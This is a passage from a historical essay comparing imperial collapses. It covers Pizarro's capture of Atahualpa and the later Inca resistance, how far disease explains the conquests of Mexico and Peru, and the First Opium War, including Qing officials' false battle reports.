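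On the march to Cajamarca, a few days before the ambush, Pizarro told one of Atahualpa's envoys that the emperor Charles's captains had fought and captured much greater lords than Atahualpa, his brother or his father. He may have meant Moctezuma, or he may only have been boasting, but either way he had given Atahualpa's side some warning that Spaniards captured rulers.

No source shows that Atahualpa had heard of Mexico. After his capture he said that neither he nor his ancestors had known anything of Christians. There is much better evidence of what he knew about Pizarro's own party. When one of Pizarro's Indian messengers visited the Inca camp and tried to frighten people with talk of swords, horses and guns, they correctly answered that the Spaniards were few, that the horses wore no armor and that there were only two guns. Atahualpa had no example of what so few Spaniards had done elsewhere,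 so his confidence was fairly reasonable.

This difference probably explains why Atahualpa entered the square, but less of what followed, since once he was a prisoner he understood the Spaniards' intentions as well as anyone.

### Why the army did not act

Several thousand of Atahualpa's armed men were close to the town when the guns went off. Hernando wrote that they offered no resistance "because it was now night." They also had few people left to give them orders, because the Spaniards had killed several of Atahualpa's councillors, the lord of Cajamarca and the great lords who carried Atahualpa's litter. In the morning the Inca camp was still full. Some Spaniards wanted to kill the soldiers or cut off their hands, but Pizarro told the soldiers to go home, except for those his men kept as servants.

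Darkness and the loss of officers can explain the Inca army's inaction for one night. But Quisquis still held Cuzco, and Chalcuchimac had about thirty-five thousand men at Jauja, in the central highlands, according to a man who had watched him count them on his cords. These generals had just beaten the other half of the empire, and they left the Spaniards alone because Atahualpa did not order an attack. When Pizarro asked Atahualpa about rumors that troops were gathering, he answered that nobody in the land would move without his permission.

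Atahualpa had reasons to wait. He feared that the Spaniards would kill him, and he offered to fill a room with gold up to a line one and a half times the height of a man, and then twice more with silver. He also feared his brother Huascar. Hernando wrote that Atahualpa secretly had Huascar killed in case Pizarro put Huascar back on the throne, but Atahualpa denied it. Whoever gave the order, Huascar's death removed the one man who might have led the empire while Atahualpa was a prisoner.

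The collection of the ransom shows how far Atahualpa's authority still reached. In January 1533 Hernando left Cajamarca with about thirty men to find out whether an army was forming at Huamachuco, then went on to Pachacamac, a hundred leagues away. Towns along the road greeted the party with dancing, and many supplied food and porters. At Pachacamac he had the idol smashed in front of its worshippers. He then went to Jauja, where Chalcuchimac stayed away at first but eventually agreed to go with him to Cajamarca, although he had an army and Hernando had only a few dozen men. Three other Spaniards traveled to Cuzco and brought back more than five hundred gold plates torn from its walls while Quisquis's troops occupied the city. The gold that the Spaniards melted down came to more than 1.3 million pesos after refining, according to *An Account of the Conquest of Peru* (English translation,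 1917) by Pedro Sancho, who succeeded Xérez as Pizarro's secretary.

The Spaniards had not conquered any of these places by force. The Inca government was still working, and the Spaniards held its ruler captive.

Atahualpa became less useful to the Spanish once he had paid his ransom. Pizarro's partner Diego de Almagro arrived in April with reinforcements, and Pizarro announced that Atahualpa was released from his promise but would stay in custody. In July, reports came in that fifty thousand men were on their way from Quito. A council of officers sentenced Atahualpa to burn, but the executioners strangled him instead after he agreed to be baptized.

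Sancho treats the plot as proven, but his translator, Philip Ainsworth Means, warned that Pizarro had inspired the account to regain the emperor's favor and that it was untruthful in places. Hernando had also ridden out in January after a report of an army near Huamachuco and found nobody there. But the danger may have been real this time. Sancho wrote that an attack had been ready earlier, and that Atahualpa delayed it because he and Chalcuchimac were both prisoners. If so, the Spaniards were safest while they kept him alive.

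### Pizarro looks for another emperor

Pizarro quickly chose a brother of Atahualpa, usually known as Túpac Huallpa, to replace him, and about fifty chiefs swore obedience to the new ruler and to Charles V. Sancho explained that the people were used to obeying and paying tribute to a single lord, and that without one each chief would set himself up independently and have to be won over separately. Pizarro was trying to avoid that work, which Cortés had done in Mexico.

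The generals from Quito did not accept the new ruler, and now no captive emperor was holding them back. They burned half of Jauja before the Spaniards arrived. Further south they caught Soto's horsemen on a steep slope, where the horses were too tired to charge, and killed five Spaniards. Almagro brought thirty more riders during the night, and in the morning the Inca troops withdrew when they saw how many Spaniards there were. If he had come a day later, the Spaniards might well have lost their best cavalry.

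But the same generals had made enemies across the highlands. The people of Jauja welcomed the Spaniards as liberators and pointed out Quito soldiers hiding in the town. Túpac Huallpa died there after a short reign. Pizarro then tried to use Chalcuchimac by telling him that a young son of Atahualpa might inherit the throne with Chalcuchimac as his captain. Sancho says Pizarro never meant to keep this offer. Later Pizarro accused Chalcuchimac of directing the attacks from captivity and had him burned alive.

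Near Cuzco the Spaniards met a better candidate for emperor, Manco, another son of Huayna Capac. He had been hiding from the Quito armies and offered to help drive them out. Pizarro told Manco that he had come all this way to free Cuzco from tyranny, and Sancho writes that Pizarro said this to please him. The Spaniards entered the city on 15 November 1533, a year to the day after they reached Cajamarca, and Manco became the next emperor. Within four days he had assembled more than five thousand warriors to pursue Quisquis.

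Because the empire ran through one person, the Spaniards had three chances to govern it, each through a different ruler. With Atahualpa as their captive, they could send a few men hundreds of miles. Túpac Huallpa brought them the submission of the chiefs at Cajamarca, and Manco brought them the support of the losing side in the civil war. The method needed a ruler whose orders people still accepted and who had some reason to cooperate. It had failed in Tenochtitlan, where the Mexica ignored Moctezuma's call for peace and chose his brother Cuitlahuac to replace him. It could not work against the stateless peoples of southern Chile, who had no emperor to seize and held out for much longer.

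### The rising under Manco

Manco had expected to rule, but the Spaniards looted Cuzco and mistreated him. Gonzalo Pizarro, another of the brothers, took Manco's wife. In the spring of 1536 Manco left the city and called up an army. Francisco Pizarro had crowned him so that people would obey him, and they obeyed when he called them to fight the Spaniards. On 6 May the army began a siege of Cuzco that lasted until March 1537. Another force under Quizo Yupanqui attacked Lima, the capital that Francisco Pizarro had founded on the coast the year before.

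Manco also knew the Spaniards by this time, having lived among them for more than two years. His soldiers killed Juan Pizarro, a fourth brother, in the fighting at Cuzco. In January 1537 Hernando Pizarro attacked Manco's headquarters at Ollantaytambo, and Manco's troops drove him back to Cuzco. Atahualpa's ignorance of the Spaniards had mattered a great deal in 1532, but Manco's knowledge of them was not enough to save him four years later.

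The Spanish side had grown in the meantime. By one estimate there were already more than three thousand Spanish soldiers in Peru in 1535, though many were far from Cuzco, and ships could bring more. The larger difference was in native allies. Hernando took about a hundred Spaniards and some thirty thousand Indians to Ollantaytambo, and the Indians fought for him even though the emperor was on the other side. The Cañari, who had not forgotten Tumebamba, supported the Spaniards, as did the Chachapoyas of the north and the Huancas around Jauja. Chilche, a Cañari chief who had once served at Huayna Capac's court, later became governor of the Yucay valley near Cuzco under the Spaniards.

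Manco could still raise a huge army, but he could not command the whole empire his father had ruled. Pizarro's first year in Peru had given the empire's discontented peoples someone to join, much as Cortés had done in Mexico. They had obeyed the emperor as long as he could punish them, and by 1536 Manco could not reach many of them.

The siege ended when Almagro returned from an expedition to Chile and took Cuzco from the Pizarros. Manco withdrew to Vilcabamba, in the forested mountains northwest of the city, and founded a smaller Inca state. The Spaniards recognized Manco's half-brother Paullu as emperor, which left two Inca rulers, neither of whom could represent the whole population.

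### Forty years or one afternoon

Almagro's war with the Pizarros gave Manco some relief. Hernando Pizarro executed Almagro in 1538, and Almagro's supporters murdered Francisco Pizarro in 1541. Gonzalo Pizarro sacked Vilcabamba in 1539, but Manco escaped and ruled there until his death in 1544. His son Sayri Túpac later came to terms with the Spanish viceroy. Miguel de Estete, the soldier who had pulled the royal fringe off Atahualpa's head at Cajamarca, then gave it to Sayri Túpac. Sayri Túpac's brother Titu Cusi ruled Vilcabamba after him and signed a treaty in 1566 that made his state a vassal of Spain.

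Historians who take this resistance seriously have moved away from the older story that a few Spaniards won Peru in an afternoon. R. Alan Covey's *Inca Apocalypse* (2020) is the main recent example. A 2023 review in the Peruvian journal *Histórica* calls it the most important narrative of the conquest in decades. According to the publisher's summary on Amazon, Covey describes an "uncertain, disruptive process" where others saw a decisive victory at Cajamarca. The near-defeat of Soto's horsemen, the long siege of Cuzco, and the number of Indian soldiers who fought for Spain all support this account.

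The day of Atahualpa's capture at Cajamarca still matters more than any other in the empire's fall. He had only just reunited the empire, and no Inca ever again governed all of it without Spanish consent. In the sense of "fall" used for all four orders, the Inca Empire fell in 1532 and 1533. Vilcabamba was a fragment, and its rulers spent decades fighting or bargaining with Spain from the edge of their former territory. The long resistance mainly changes the explanation of the fall. Capturing the emperor quickly broke the center of the empire, but the Spaniards needed Indian allies, reinforcements and a long series of wars to control the provinces. In 1572 the viceroy Francisco de Toledo sent an army into Vilcabamba. His men captured Manco's son Túpac Amaru, the last Inca to rule there, and Toledo had him beheaded in Cuzco.

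## How much disease explains in Mexico and Peru

Smallpox reached Mexico in the spring of 1520, and by August 1521 the Aztec Empire had fallen. Over the following century most of the native people of Mexico and Peru died, many of them from diseases that were new to the Americas. Many writers have concluded that disease was the main reason the conquests succeeded. The historian Alfred Crosby gave this idea its usual name in 1976, *virgin soil epidemics*, meaning epidemics among people who have never been exposed to a disease and so have almost no immune defense against it. Jared Diamond brought the idea to a much larger public in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997). According to the short version on PBS's *Guns Germs & Steel*, smallpox devastated the Inca Empire before Pizarro arrived, killed the emperor Huayna Capac and set off a civil war, and the new diseases killed an estimated 90% of Native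 Americans.

This account combines two claims, that disease decided the wars and that it depopulated the land afterwards. Either could be true without the other. The death of one king can decide a war, while an epidemic twenty years after a surrender can kill millions without changing who won.

### Smallpox and the siege of Tenochtitlan

The dates for Mexico are good enough to test the claim about the war. *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe* (McCaa 1995) traces the disease to the expedition of Pánfilo de Narváez, which landed near Veracruz around April 1520. Lucas Vázquez de Ayllón, a Spanish judge who sailed with him, wrote to Charles V that August that he had found very few people left on the island of Cozumel. He blamed smallpox brought by Cuban Indians who had come with earlier Spaniards. The Cuban Indians in Narváez's fleet then gave it to the people of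 the mainland. Later chroniclers blamed an enslaved African instead.

Smallpox took until about September to travel the 150 miles to Tepeaca and Tlaxcala, and it reached Tenochtitlan in September or October. It therefore played no part in Cortés's first alliances and did not help him on the night of 30 June, when the Mexica drove him out of the city. The epidemic in the capital lasted about sixty days. People covered in pustules could not turn over in bed, according to the Florentine Codex, and many starved because nobody was well enough to feed them. The epidemic had passed by the time Cortés returned to the valley in January 1521, and the siege began only in late May.

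Historians disagree about how many people died. Francis Brooks called the epidemic "a mild attack of smallpox," no worse than Europeans were used to. He thought the high figures came from a Franciscan friar, Motolinía, who wanted a parallel to the plagues of Egypt. McCaa was at first somewhat sympathetic to this argument but ended up rejecting it. He found that Brooks had used a bad copy of Motolinía's text, made by someone who knew no Nahuatl. Motolinía wrote that half the people had died in some provinces and a little less in others, but the copyist wrote that more than half had died in most provinces. Bernardino Vázquez de Tapia, who fought at the siege, said that more than a quarter had died. McCaa thinks the true share lay between a tenth and a half, perhaps near the middle. If Tenochtitlan had 250,000 people and a quarter of them died, it lost about 60,000 in two months.

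It is much less clear that the Mexica suffered more than their enemies. Tepeaca and Tlaxcala caught smallpox before Tenochtitlan did. Diego Muñoz Camargo, a chronicler of Tlaxcala writing in the 1580s, thought the 1520 epidemic must have been the worst of the three great epidemics there that century. It killed Maxixcatl, the ruler who had done most to bring the Tlaxcalans over to Cortés.

However, smallpox did more political damage to the Mexica. It killed Moctezuma's successor, Cuitlahuac, after eighty days in office, probably in late November or early December. New Mexica rulers usually began by raiding subject towns to show that they still had to obey. Cuitlahuac's young successor, Cuauhtémoc, had no time for this, and Cortés was already winning those towns over one by one. Cortés wrote that when chiefs died in towns allied with him, the people asked him to name successors. He was justifying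 his habit of appointing rulers without royal permission, so he may have exaggerated, but if he was even partly right, deaths among his allies increased his influence. Few of his own men can have fallen ill, since nearly everyone in Spain caught smallpox as a child.

The disease also weakened the Mexica army. Bernal Díaz thought the Spaniards entered Texcoco unopposed partly because many warriors were still recovering. Vázquez de Tapia said the deaths of so many captains and warriors ended the fighting sooner. He was asking the crown to pay him for his part in the siege, so he had no obvious reason to credit the epidemic with part of the victory.

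Smallpox probably shortened the war and may have been the reason Cortés could attack as early as 1521, but it did not win the war for him. The Mexica held out for about eleven weeks against a very large army, most of whose soldiers came from towns that had been through the same epidemic. The best argument for a larger role is the death of Cuitlahuac, who had beaten the Spaniards once and might have kept more of the subject towns loyal. But that argument would be about as strong if the epidemic had killed only a few thousand others.

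### What killed Huayna Capac

In Peru the claim depends even more on one death. Huayna Capac died around 1527, and Ninan Cuyochi, a son who might have succeeded him, died soon afterwards. Two other sons, Huascar and Atahualpa, then fought a war that had just ended when Pizarro reached Cajamarca. If smallpox killed the emperor, a European disease had split the empire before Pizarro set out to conquer it. Some historians think the virus came overland from earlier Spanish expeditions to the north and east, passing from one people to the next faster than the Spaniards could travel.

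The evidence that smallpox killed Huayna Capac is weak. McCaa, Nimlos and Hampe Martínez (2013), in *Why Blame Smallpox?*, call the documentary case for any smallpox epidemic in the Andes before 1558 "thin and contradictory." Many independent sources record Cuitlahuac's death in Mexico, but the sources for Huayna Capac's are short passages in chronicles, few of which say plainly that he died of smallpox. In one chronicle, quoted by Martínez Castilla (2020) in *Ao germe o que é do germe* ("To the Germ What Belongs to the Germ"), he dies of measles and smallpox after hiding inside a rock for fear of death, with orders to keep the news secret. Other writers mention only fevers, and Garcilaso writes that he fell ill after bathing in a lake.

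A draft paper from the Interamerican Institute collects these versions and proposes a different disease, bartonellosis, a bacterial infection carried by sand flies. It is native to the Andes, causes fever and a severe rash, and has broken out in armies on the march and among laborers on public works. Huayna Capac had been campaigning with an army for years. The Spaniards did not know the disease and could easily have called it smallpox. This is only a conjecture, and several important chroniclers do name smallpox, but it shows that a fever and a rash are not enough to prove that the disease came from Europe.

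Titu Cusi, the Inca ruler, had smallpox scars on his face in 1565, when he was about forty. He could have caught the disease as a small child in the 1520s or in an epidemic after 1558, so his scars do not show whether smallpox had reached Peru by the 1520s.

The emperor's death mattered whatever its cause, because it left two sons strong enough to fight over the empire. Disease can be blamed for the succession war with some confidence, but it is much less certain that the disease was European. An epidemic may well have killed many people in the 1520s, but the country was still populated when the Spaniards took Cajamarca, and Atahualpa and Manco had plenty of soldiers afterwards.

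### What ancient DNA can show

Since 2018, geneticists have been able to identify some of the diseases from DNA in human remains. Vågene, Herbig and colleagues (2018), in *Salmonella enterica genomes from victims of a major sixteenth-century epidemic in Mexico*, studied a cemetery at Teposcolula-Yucundaa in Oaxaca. Historical and archaeological evidence links the cemetery to the epidemic of 1545 to 1550, which the Nahuas called *cocoliztli*, roughly "pestilence." The team used a program to search all the DNA in the samples for traces of known pathogens, and found *Salmonella enterica* Paratyphi C in ten people. This bacterium causes paratyphoid fever, which spreads mainly through contaminated food and water.

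Team member Kirsten Bos told reporters that the bacterium was a strong candidate but that the team could not be certain it had caused the epidemic. According to AFP's *500 years later, scientists finger germ behind Mexican 'pestilence'* (2018), the search covered bacteria and DNA viruses with known genomes, so it could not have found measles or influenza, which are RNA viruses. *Ancient viral genomes reveal introduction of human pathogenic viruses into Mexico*, a later study of colonial burials, still lists the cause of the deadliest epidemics in New Spain as unknown.

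The bacterium may well have come from Europe. *Pan-genome Analysis of Ancient and Modern Salmonella enterica Demonstrates Genomic Stability* reports Paratyphi C in a young woman who died in Trondheim, Norway, about 800 years ago, so Europe had the disease long before Cortés sailed. Other researchers found a related strain in a soldier at the siege of Barcelona in 1652. These finds don't rule out an older American strain that nobody has found.

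Genetic evidence of smallpox itself came only in July 2026, when a team from Chile and Ireland published two virus genomes from Camarones 9, an Inca-period cemetery on the coast of northern Chile. Two of the thirteen people tested, a woman in her early thirties and a man of about twenty, carried nearly identical viruses from a branch that split off from other European strains around 1296 and has since died out. Trinity College Dublin's *Ancient genomes reveal how European colonisation brought smallpox to the Americas* (2026) calls this the strongest direct evidence that colonization brought the disease.

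The find cannot settle the argument about Huayna Capac, because the two people lived at some time between 1492 and 1631, according to Scott in *Discover* magazine. That range begins before Pizarro was in Peru and ends about a century after he took Cajamarca. The find also can't be used to estimate a death rate. The eleven people without smallpox DNA may have died before the virus arrived, escaped infection, or been infected but left bones too badly preserved to show it, the study's senior author explained in *Telltale DNA*, a news report from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious-disease center.

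The genomes do offer evidence of how dangerous the virus was. Smallpox lost roughly one or two working genes per century, and the strain from Chile had lost fewer than later ones. Zimmer (2026) reports in the *New York Times* that the virus may have been fairly mild until about the 1700s. Spanish records fit this. A chronicle of Seville for 1420 notes that many children had died of smallpox and adds that "it was a good year for bread and for wine."

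Archaeologists have also failed to find most of the dead. A 2026 survey by Alex Garcia-Putnam and colleagues found no documented mass graves from colonial smallpox anywhere in the Americas, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Archaeologists Analyze How Diseases Impacted Indigenous Populations in the Americas* (2026). Perhaps nobody has dug in the right places, or too few people were left to bury the dead. Acid soils in the tropics also destroy DNA. The missing remains are a reason to distrust precise figures, but they cast little doubt on the epidemics, because many independent texts describe the deaths.

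### How many people died, and why

No census of Mexico exists for 1519, and estimates of its population that year run from 4.5 million to 30 million. Sherburne Cook and Woodrow Borah, who produced the highest modern figures, used records of the tribute that towns paid to estimate the number of taxpayers, then estimated how many people lived in each taxpaying household. Small errors at each step multiply. Ángel Rosenblat, whose estimate is at the low end, relied on Spanish figures compiled before 1570, by which time two great epidemics had passed.

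Estimates of the original population differ by a factor of six. Estimates of the decline are closer together, and some scholars who disagree about the original population agree that most of it was gone by 1600. Rosenblat's figures imply that Mexico lost less than a quarter of its people over the century, and George Kubler's imply about half. McCaa concludes that the loss was more than half, probably more than three quarters, and over 90% in some tropical lowlands. For Peru, the archaeologist R. Alan Covey told CIDRAP that census data from the 1570s show the population falling by about half in roughly thirty years.

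It is harder to explain why so many of the sick died. Jones (2003), in *Virgin Soils Revisited*, objects that "no immunity" can mean at least three different things. People may have lacked genes that protected Europeans, or antibodies from a childhood infection, or the strength to fight off a disease because they were hungry and exhausted. Crosby himself played down the genetic explanation, but many later writers did not. Jones thinks they found it attractive partly because it implies the deaths were inevitable and so nobody's fault. He concedes that a lack of earlier exposure may have mattered, but doubts anyone can ever measure how much.

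There is good evidence that nursing made a large difference. Smallpox patients often die because they cannot fetch water or food. During an epidemic among the Hopi in 1898 and 1899, 24 of 421 patients who accepted nursing died, about 6%. Another settlement, half that size, refused nursing, and 163 people died there, about 74%. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but a twelvefold gap is hard to explain without nursing. In 1520 adults and children fell ill together because nobody had had the disease before, and many houses had nobody left to nurse the sick.

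The timing of the epidemics helps separate the causes. Smallpox struck central Mexico in 1520, before the Spaniards governed it, so forced labor and colonial taxes cannot explain those deaths, though war may explain some. Most people probably died because the population had no earlier exposure to the disease. By the epidemic of 1545, Spaniards had ruled for a generation. Francisco Ceynos, a royal judge who reached Mexico in 1530, wrote that its people had declined as much from excessive taxes and mistreatment as from illness. The friar Sahagún, who said he had buried ten thousand people in Tlatelolco, thought the 1545 epidemic was the deadliest. If it was paratyphoid, dirty water and crowding would have helped it spread.

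Disease caused most of the deaths in Mexico and Peru after the Spaniards arrived. War killed far fewer people, except in places such as Cholula and Tenochtitlan. But disease is not a full explanation for the loss of population, because Spanish rule left people hungrier, more crowded and less able to look after one another, and the epidemics kept coming. Disease also explains little about why the empires fell, since most of the deaths came after the Spaniards had won.

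### A shock that nobody directed

Disease differed from every other foreign danger these empires faced because their rulers could not watch it, fight it or try to buy it off. Moctezuma's lookouts could count ships and horses, but they could not see an infection. McCaa notes that no living Spaniards were in Tenochtitlan when smallpox broke out there. In Peru, smallpox arrived several years before Pizarro's army, if the chroniclers who named the disease were right.

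Nobody planned the effects of smallpox. Narváez's expedition, sent to arrest Cortés, ended up bringing him more men and infecting his enemies. Most of the Spaniards had survived the disease as children, so it favored them, but it could also hurt them by killing their allies. When the defeated Spaniards retreated to Tlaxcala in July 1520, the Tlaxcalan leader Maxixcatl argued successfully for keeping the alliance. Smallpox was already spreading inland from the coast, and it killed him a few months later. Had he died before the debate, the Tlaxcalans might have heard only the case against the Spaniards.

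## Qing China and an enemy it knew but misjudged

*Re-Evaluating the Earliest Anglo-Chinese Encounters* (Liu, 2025) dates the first English attempt to trade with China to 1553. By the time Britain and the Qing went to war in 1839, British merchants had been buying tea at Canton for well over a century. At least one emperor had thought hard about what the British might do, but the court still misjudged them in 1839 and for most of the war.

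### Canton and the Macartney embassy

The Qing closely supervised the Western merchants at Canton. According to MIT Visualizing Cultures' *The Opium Trade*, the merchants lived in a small area beside their warehouses for a few months a year, without their families. They had to deal with a licensed guild of Chinese merchants, the Cohong, and could not approach officials directly. Duties on the trade went straight to the department that ran the emperor's household, so the court had good reason to keep it going. China exported 92,000 pounds of tea in 1700 and 2.7 million pounds in 1751. By 1800 Britain's East India Company alone was buying 23 million pounds a year, and the British worried about how much silver they were spending on it.

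The British blamed the Canton rules for their poor sales in China. In 1792 George III sent George Macartney, a former governor of Madras, to ask for better terms. When he arrived the next year, nobody in Beijing knew why he had come, according to a review in the London Review of Books. The confusion was largely Britain's doing, because the East India Company had written that the embassy was coming to congratulate the Qianlong emperor on his birthday. The emperor learned what Macartney wanted only at the end of September 1793, when he read a translation of the British requests. These included a permanent ambassador in Beijing, more ports, lower duties, an island near Zhoushan on the central coast, and land near Canton.

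The Qianlong emperor refused all the British embassy's requests in a letter to George III, famous for its remark that China had no use for British manufactures. Readers have usually taken the letter as proof that he had no idea how strong Britain was. Harrison (2017), in *The Qianlong Emperor's Letter to George III*, found from Qing documents that the emperor was worried about an attack. Just before the embassy left Beijing, he warned the governors of the coastal provinces that England was "stronger and fiercer than the other countries in the Western Ocean" and might make trouble. He told them to strengthen their defenses and plan how to keep the English from occupying the islands around Zhoushan and Macao. He also ordered customs officials at Canton to stop their clerks extorting money and not to raise duties, in case the British used either as an excuse.

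Harrison traces the older story to the 1920s, when Chinese scholars published the first documents on the embassy. They chose papers that showed the recently fallen dynasty's obsession with ceremony, and left out the military ones. A collection of more than 600 documents was not published until 1996. In 1995, the historian Mao Haijian took the embassy's failure as a sign that the Qing thought China "was not just part of the world—it was the world," in his celebrated book on the first Opium War. *British Understandings of Manchu–Chinese Relations in Qing China and Sino-British Diplomacy*, in *The English Historical Review*, quotes this line.

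Harrison has the better evidence for 1793, but Mao may be closer to the truth about the officials of 1839. They must have had plenty of warnings, since a survey of Guangdong's coastal defenses published in 1838 included the emperor's instructions on how to respond to the embassy. But no attack had come for more than forty years, so a British demand for an island must have looked like a problem the dynasty had already dealt with.

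### Opium and Commissioner Lin

The British eventually found that the Chinese would buy opium. After the East India Company took Bengal in 1757, it had opium grown there in large quantities, and smugglers carried the drug into China, where it was illegal. The trade grew from about 4,000 chests a year in 1790 to 18,000 in 1828 and 40,000 in 1839, with each chest holding about 140 pounds. By then China had perhaps ten million smokers, two million of them addicted. Silver now flowed out of China, which unsettled the currency, and the court worried about opium use in the army.

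In the 1830s the Qing court saw the British mainly as part of a domestic opium problem. Some officials wanted to legalize the drug and tax it. Others wanted to punish everyone involved, including foreign importers, and the Daoguang emperor sided with them. He met nineteen times with Lin Zexu, an energetic provincial official famous for his honesty, and then sent him to Canton with full powers to end the trade.

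Lin arrived in March 1839 and shut the foreign merchants in their quarter until they gave up their opium. He then destroyed more than 20,000 chests, about half a year's supply. Charles Elliot, the British superintendent of trade, had told the merchants to hand their stock to him first and promised that the British government would cover their losses. His promise turned a seizure from smugglers into a debt that Britain could try to collect by force.

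On the eve of the war, Lin wrote that the British would surely not attack, according to *Mao Haijian and the Beginning of the End of Dynastic China* (Lawson, 2018). He had written to Queen Victoria that foreign countries could not do without Chinese tea and rhubarb for a single day. The Qianlong emperor had believed much the same about Russia's need for rhubarb in 1789. Lin also thought a moral appeal might work. He gave his letter to the captain of a ship whose Quaker owners opposed the drug trade, but the Foreign Office in London refused to accept it.

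His mistake was understandable, since the merchants he dealt with had nearly always given in when officials stopped their trade. He knew much less about how the British government would behave, because the Canton rules kept Chinese officials from dealing with it directly. British authorities in India declared war on that government's behalf on 31 January 1840.

### The fleet goes around Canton

The first real battle had already taken place on 3 November 1839 at Chuanbi, below Canton, where two British sailing frigates fought 29 Chinese war junks and fire-boats. The frigates sank or badly damaged several of the Chinese vessels and killed at least 15 men, while one British sailor was wounded.

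The main expedition arrived in June 1840. According to an essay from MIT Visualizing Cultures, it had 48 ships, including 16 warships with 540 guns and four armed steamers, and about 4,000 fighting men. Many of the soldiers were Indian. Lin had assembled his forces at Canton, but the British left a blockade there and sailed north with the rest of the fleet. On 4 July, officials from Zhoushan came aboard a British warship and asked why anyone was threatening them over a dispute in Canton. The next day the British occupied Zhoushan, the island that the Qianlong emperor had told his governors to guard.

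The Zhoushan officials' question was reasonable, because officials in Canton had long handled dealings with the British. But the British now wanted to reach the emperor, and late in August their fleet anchored near Tianjin, the port for Beijing. The emperor blamed Lin and dismissed him. Lin's successor, Qishan, persuaded the British to return to Canton to negotiate.

The talks stalled, and on 7 January 1841 the British attacked Chuanbi again. They took two forts in an hour and killed perhaps 500 men or more, while 38 British were wounded and none killed. Qishan then agreed to cede Hong Kong and pay six million dollars, but neither government accepted the deal. The British foreign secretary, Lord Palmerston, dismissed Elliot for asking too little. The emperor had Qishan condemned to death for his concessions, but later commuted the sentence to exile.

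### How the emperor learned about his defeats

Qishan had told the emperor frankly that Qing forces were no match for the British. Officials who lied fared better, and Mao's book is the best-known account of their lies. He found that officials persistently and deliberately sent false reports about the fighting, according to the South China Morning Post's *False accounting sparks war of words*.

The boldest liar was Yishan, a Manchu general the emperor had sent to crush the British at Canton. In late May 1841 the British surrounded the city, and Yishan paid them six million dollars to leave. On 26 May, with white flags already flying, he wrote to Beijing that his troops had sunk a steamship and burned a three-masted warship. The emperor wrote "very good" on the report.

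Yishan still had to explain the ransom and the peace. On 4 June he sent a story in which the British chiefs came to the city wall, pointed to heaven and to their hearts, took off their hats, bowed and threw down their weapons. They asked only to be allowed to trade and to collect what Chinese merchants owed them, which let Yishan present the ransom as a debt repayment. He also claimed that the British held the hills north of the city because gunfire to the south had kept them from delivering their petition there.

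The emperor read this on 18 June and believed it. He agreed to resume trade and have the debts paid, remarking that people with "the character of dogs and goats" were not worth haggling with. On 28 July he began withdrawing reinforcements from the coast, because he hated spending money and the tens of thousands of extra soldiers were expensive. On 26 August a new British expedition took Xiamen, in Fujian. Yishan meanwhile recommended 554 men for rewards, which gave much of Canton a reason to keep quiet.

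Mao blames the system more than the officials who lied. The court knew so little about British weapons that it blamed every defeat on cowardice or incompetence, and officials could be put to death for either, so reporting a defeat accurately meant confessing to a crime. Mao considers Lin honest about the most important things, but even Lin reported the 1839 battle at Chuanbi as a success. In August 1840 he also reported a success after a British raid near Macao, where Chinese officials admitted to seven or eight deaths and British observers thought the true number was ten times higher.

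Ordinary people also exaggerated. After the ransom, some ten thousand villagers with hoes, spears and a few old guns surrounded a detachment of Indian soldiers near Sanyuanli, outside Canton, in a rainstorm that wet the soldiers' muskets. The villagers killed one soldier and wounded 15. People were soon saying that 80 or 90 British had died, and many around Canton came to believe that the villagers would have won the war if officials had not called them off.

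Distance alone cannot explain the emperor's ignorance. Yishan's report took two weeks to reach Beijing, while Elliot did not learn until late July that Palmerston had dismissed him on 21 April. The British government was much further from the war than the emperor was, yet it had a better idea of who was winning. Part of the reason must be that British officers had little bad news to report and much less to fear from reporting it than Qing officials did.

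The lies' effect on the outcome is less clear. They probably left the Qing with fewer troops on the coast in August 1841, and they may have prolonged the war by making the emperor think that the British would stop fighting in return for trade. Accurate reports might have led him to settle earlier and on better terms, but he would still have had no ships that could stop the British fleet.

### Steamships and the Grand Canal

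Elliot's replacement, Sir Henry Pottinger, reached China in August 1841 with orders to take the war north again. By the middle of October the British held Xiamen, Zhoushan and the port of Ningbo. In March 1842 thousands of Chinese troops tried to retake Ningbo, and the British trapped a long column of them in a narrow street and killed more than 400 without losing a man. Reinforcements from India brought the expedition to about 12,000 fighting men, with 15 warships, five steam frigates and five iron steamers that could work in shallow water.

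The most famous of the steamers was the *Nemesis*, which the East India Company had ordered from a Liverpool shipyard. The ship drew only six feet of water fully loaded. At Chuanbi in January 1841 it blew up a war junk with a rocket, and that May, according to The Victorian Web, its captain found the landing place from which the British general Sir Hugh Gough attacked Canton. Steamers could also tow the big sailing warships against wind and tide until their guns were in range. This mattered most on rivers, where it determined how far inland the heavy guns could go.

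The expedition moved up the coast to the mouth of the Yangtze. At Zhapu, on 18 May, the British lost nine or ten men and killed five or six hundred. When they entered the town, they found women and children whom their own families had killed to keep them from being captured. Shanghai, then a modest town, fell on 19 June.

On 21 July the British attacked Zhenjiang, 150 miles up the Yangtze, where the Grand Canal crosses the river. The canal carried grain from the rich south to Beijing. Close to 3,000 Manchu, Mongol and Chinese soldiers fought stubbornly to hold the city against about 7,000 attackers. Britain officially recorded 38 killed and 126 wounded, its heaviest losses of the war. A naval surgeon thought the real loss was nearer 200 and remembered an extraordinary number of deaths from sunstroke. The Qing commander, Hailin, burned in his own house, according to the National Army Museum.

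The Qing had more than 200,000 regular soldiers by one count, but most were in small garrisons, and they were outnumbered at the most important battle. The British could land their whole army wherever they liked, while the Qing had to guard the entire coast and move their troops on foot.

Early in August the fleet anchored off Nanjing. Yilibu, a senior official there, reported that the enemy had already stopped the transport of salt and grain. He wrote that this was no skin disease but "a trouble in our heart and stomach." On 29 August the Qing signed the Treaty of Nanjing, agreeing to open the five ports, give up Hong Kong, end the Cohong's monopoly and pay 21 million dollars, three and a half times what Qishan had accepted nineteen months earlier.

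A report to the British government in 1847 listed 69 British dead and 451 wounded in combat, and an estimated 18,000 to 20,000 Chinese killed or wounded. A lower estimate of Chinese casualties is about 3,100 killed and 4,500 wounded. Disease killed far more of the invaders than the Qing army did. Their hospitals recorded 448 deaths in less than six months of 1840, more than six times the combat deaths of the entire war.

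Cortés and Pizarro had needed thousands of local soldiers, but the British won without them. They hired Chinese laborers and relied on Chinese smugglers to sell their opium, and Yishan complained to the emperor about "Han traitors," but no group in China fought alongside them as the Tlaxcalans had fought alongside Cortés. The British did not need such allies because they wanted a treaty and had no plan to govern the country. They only had to frighten a court that could sign for the whole empire, and they did so by blocking the Grand Canal.

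### The second war

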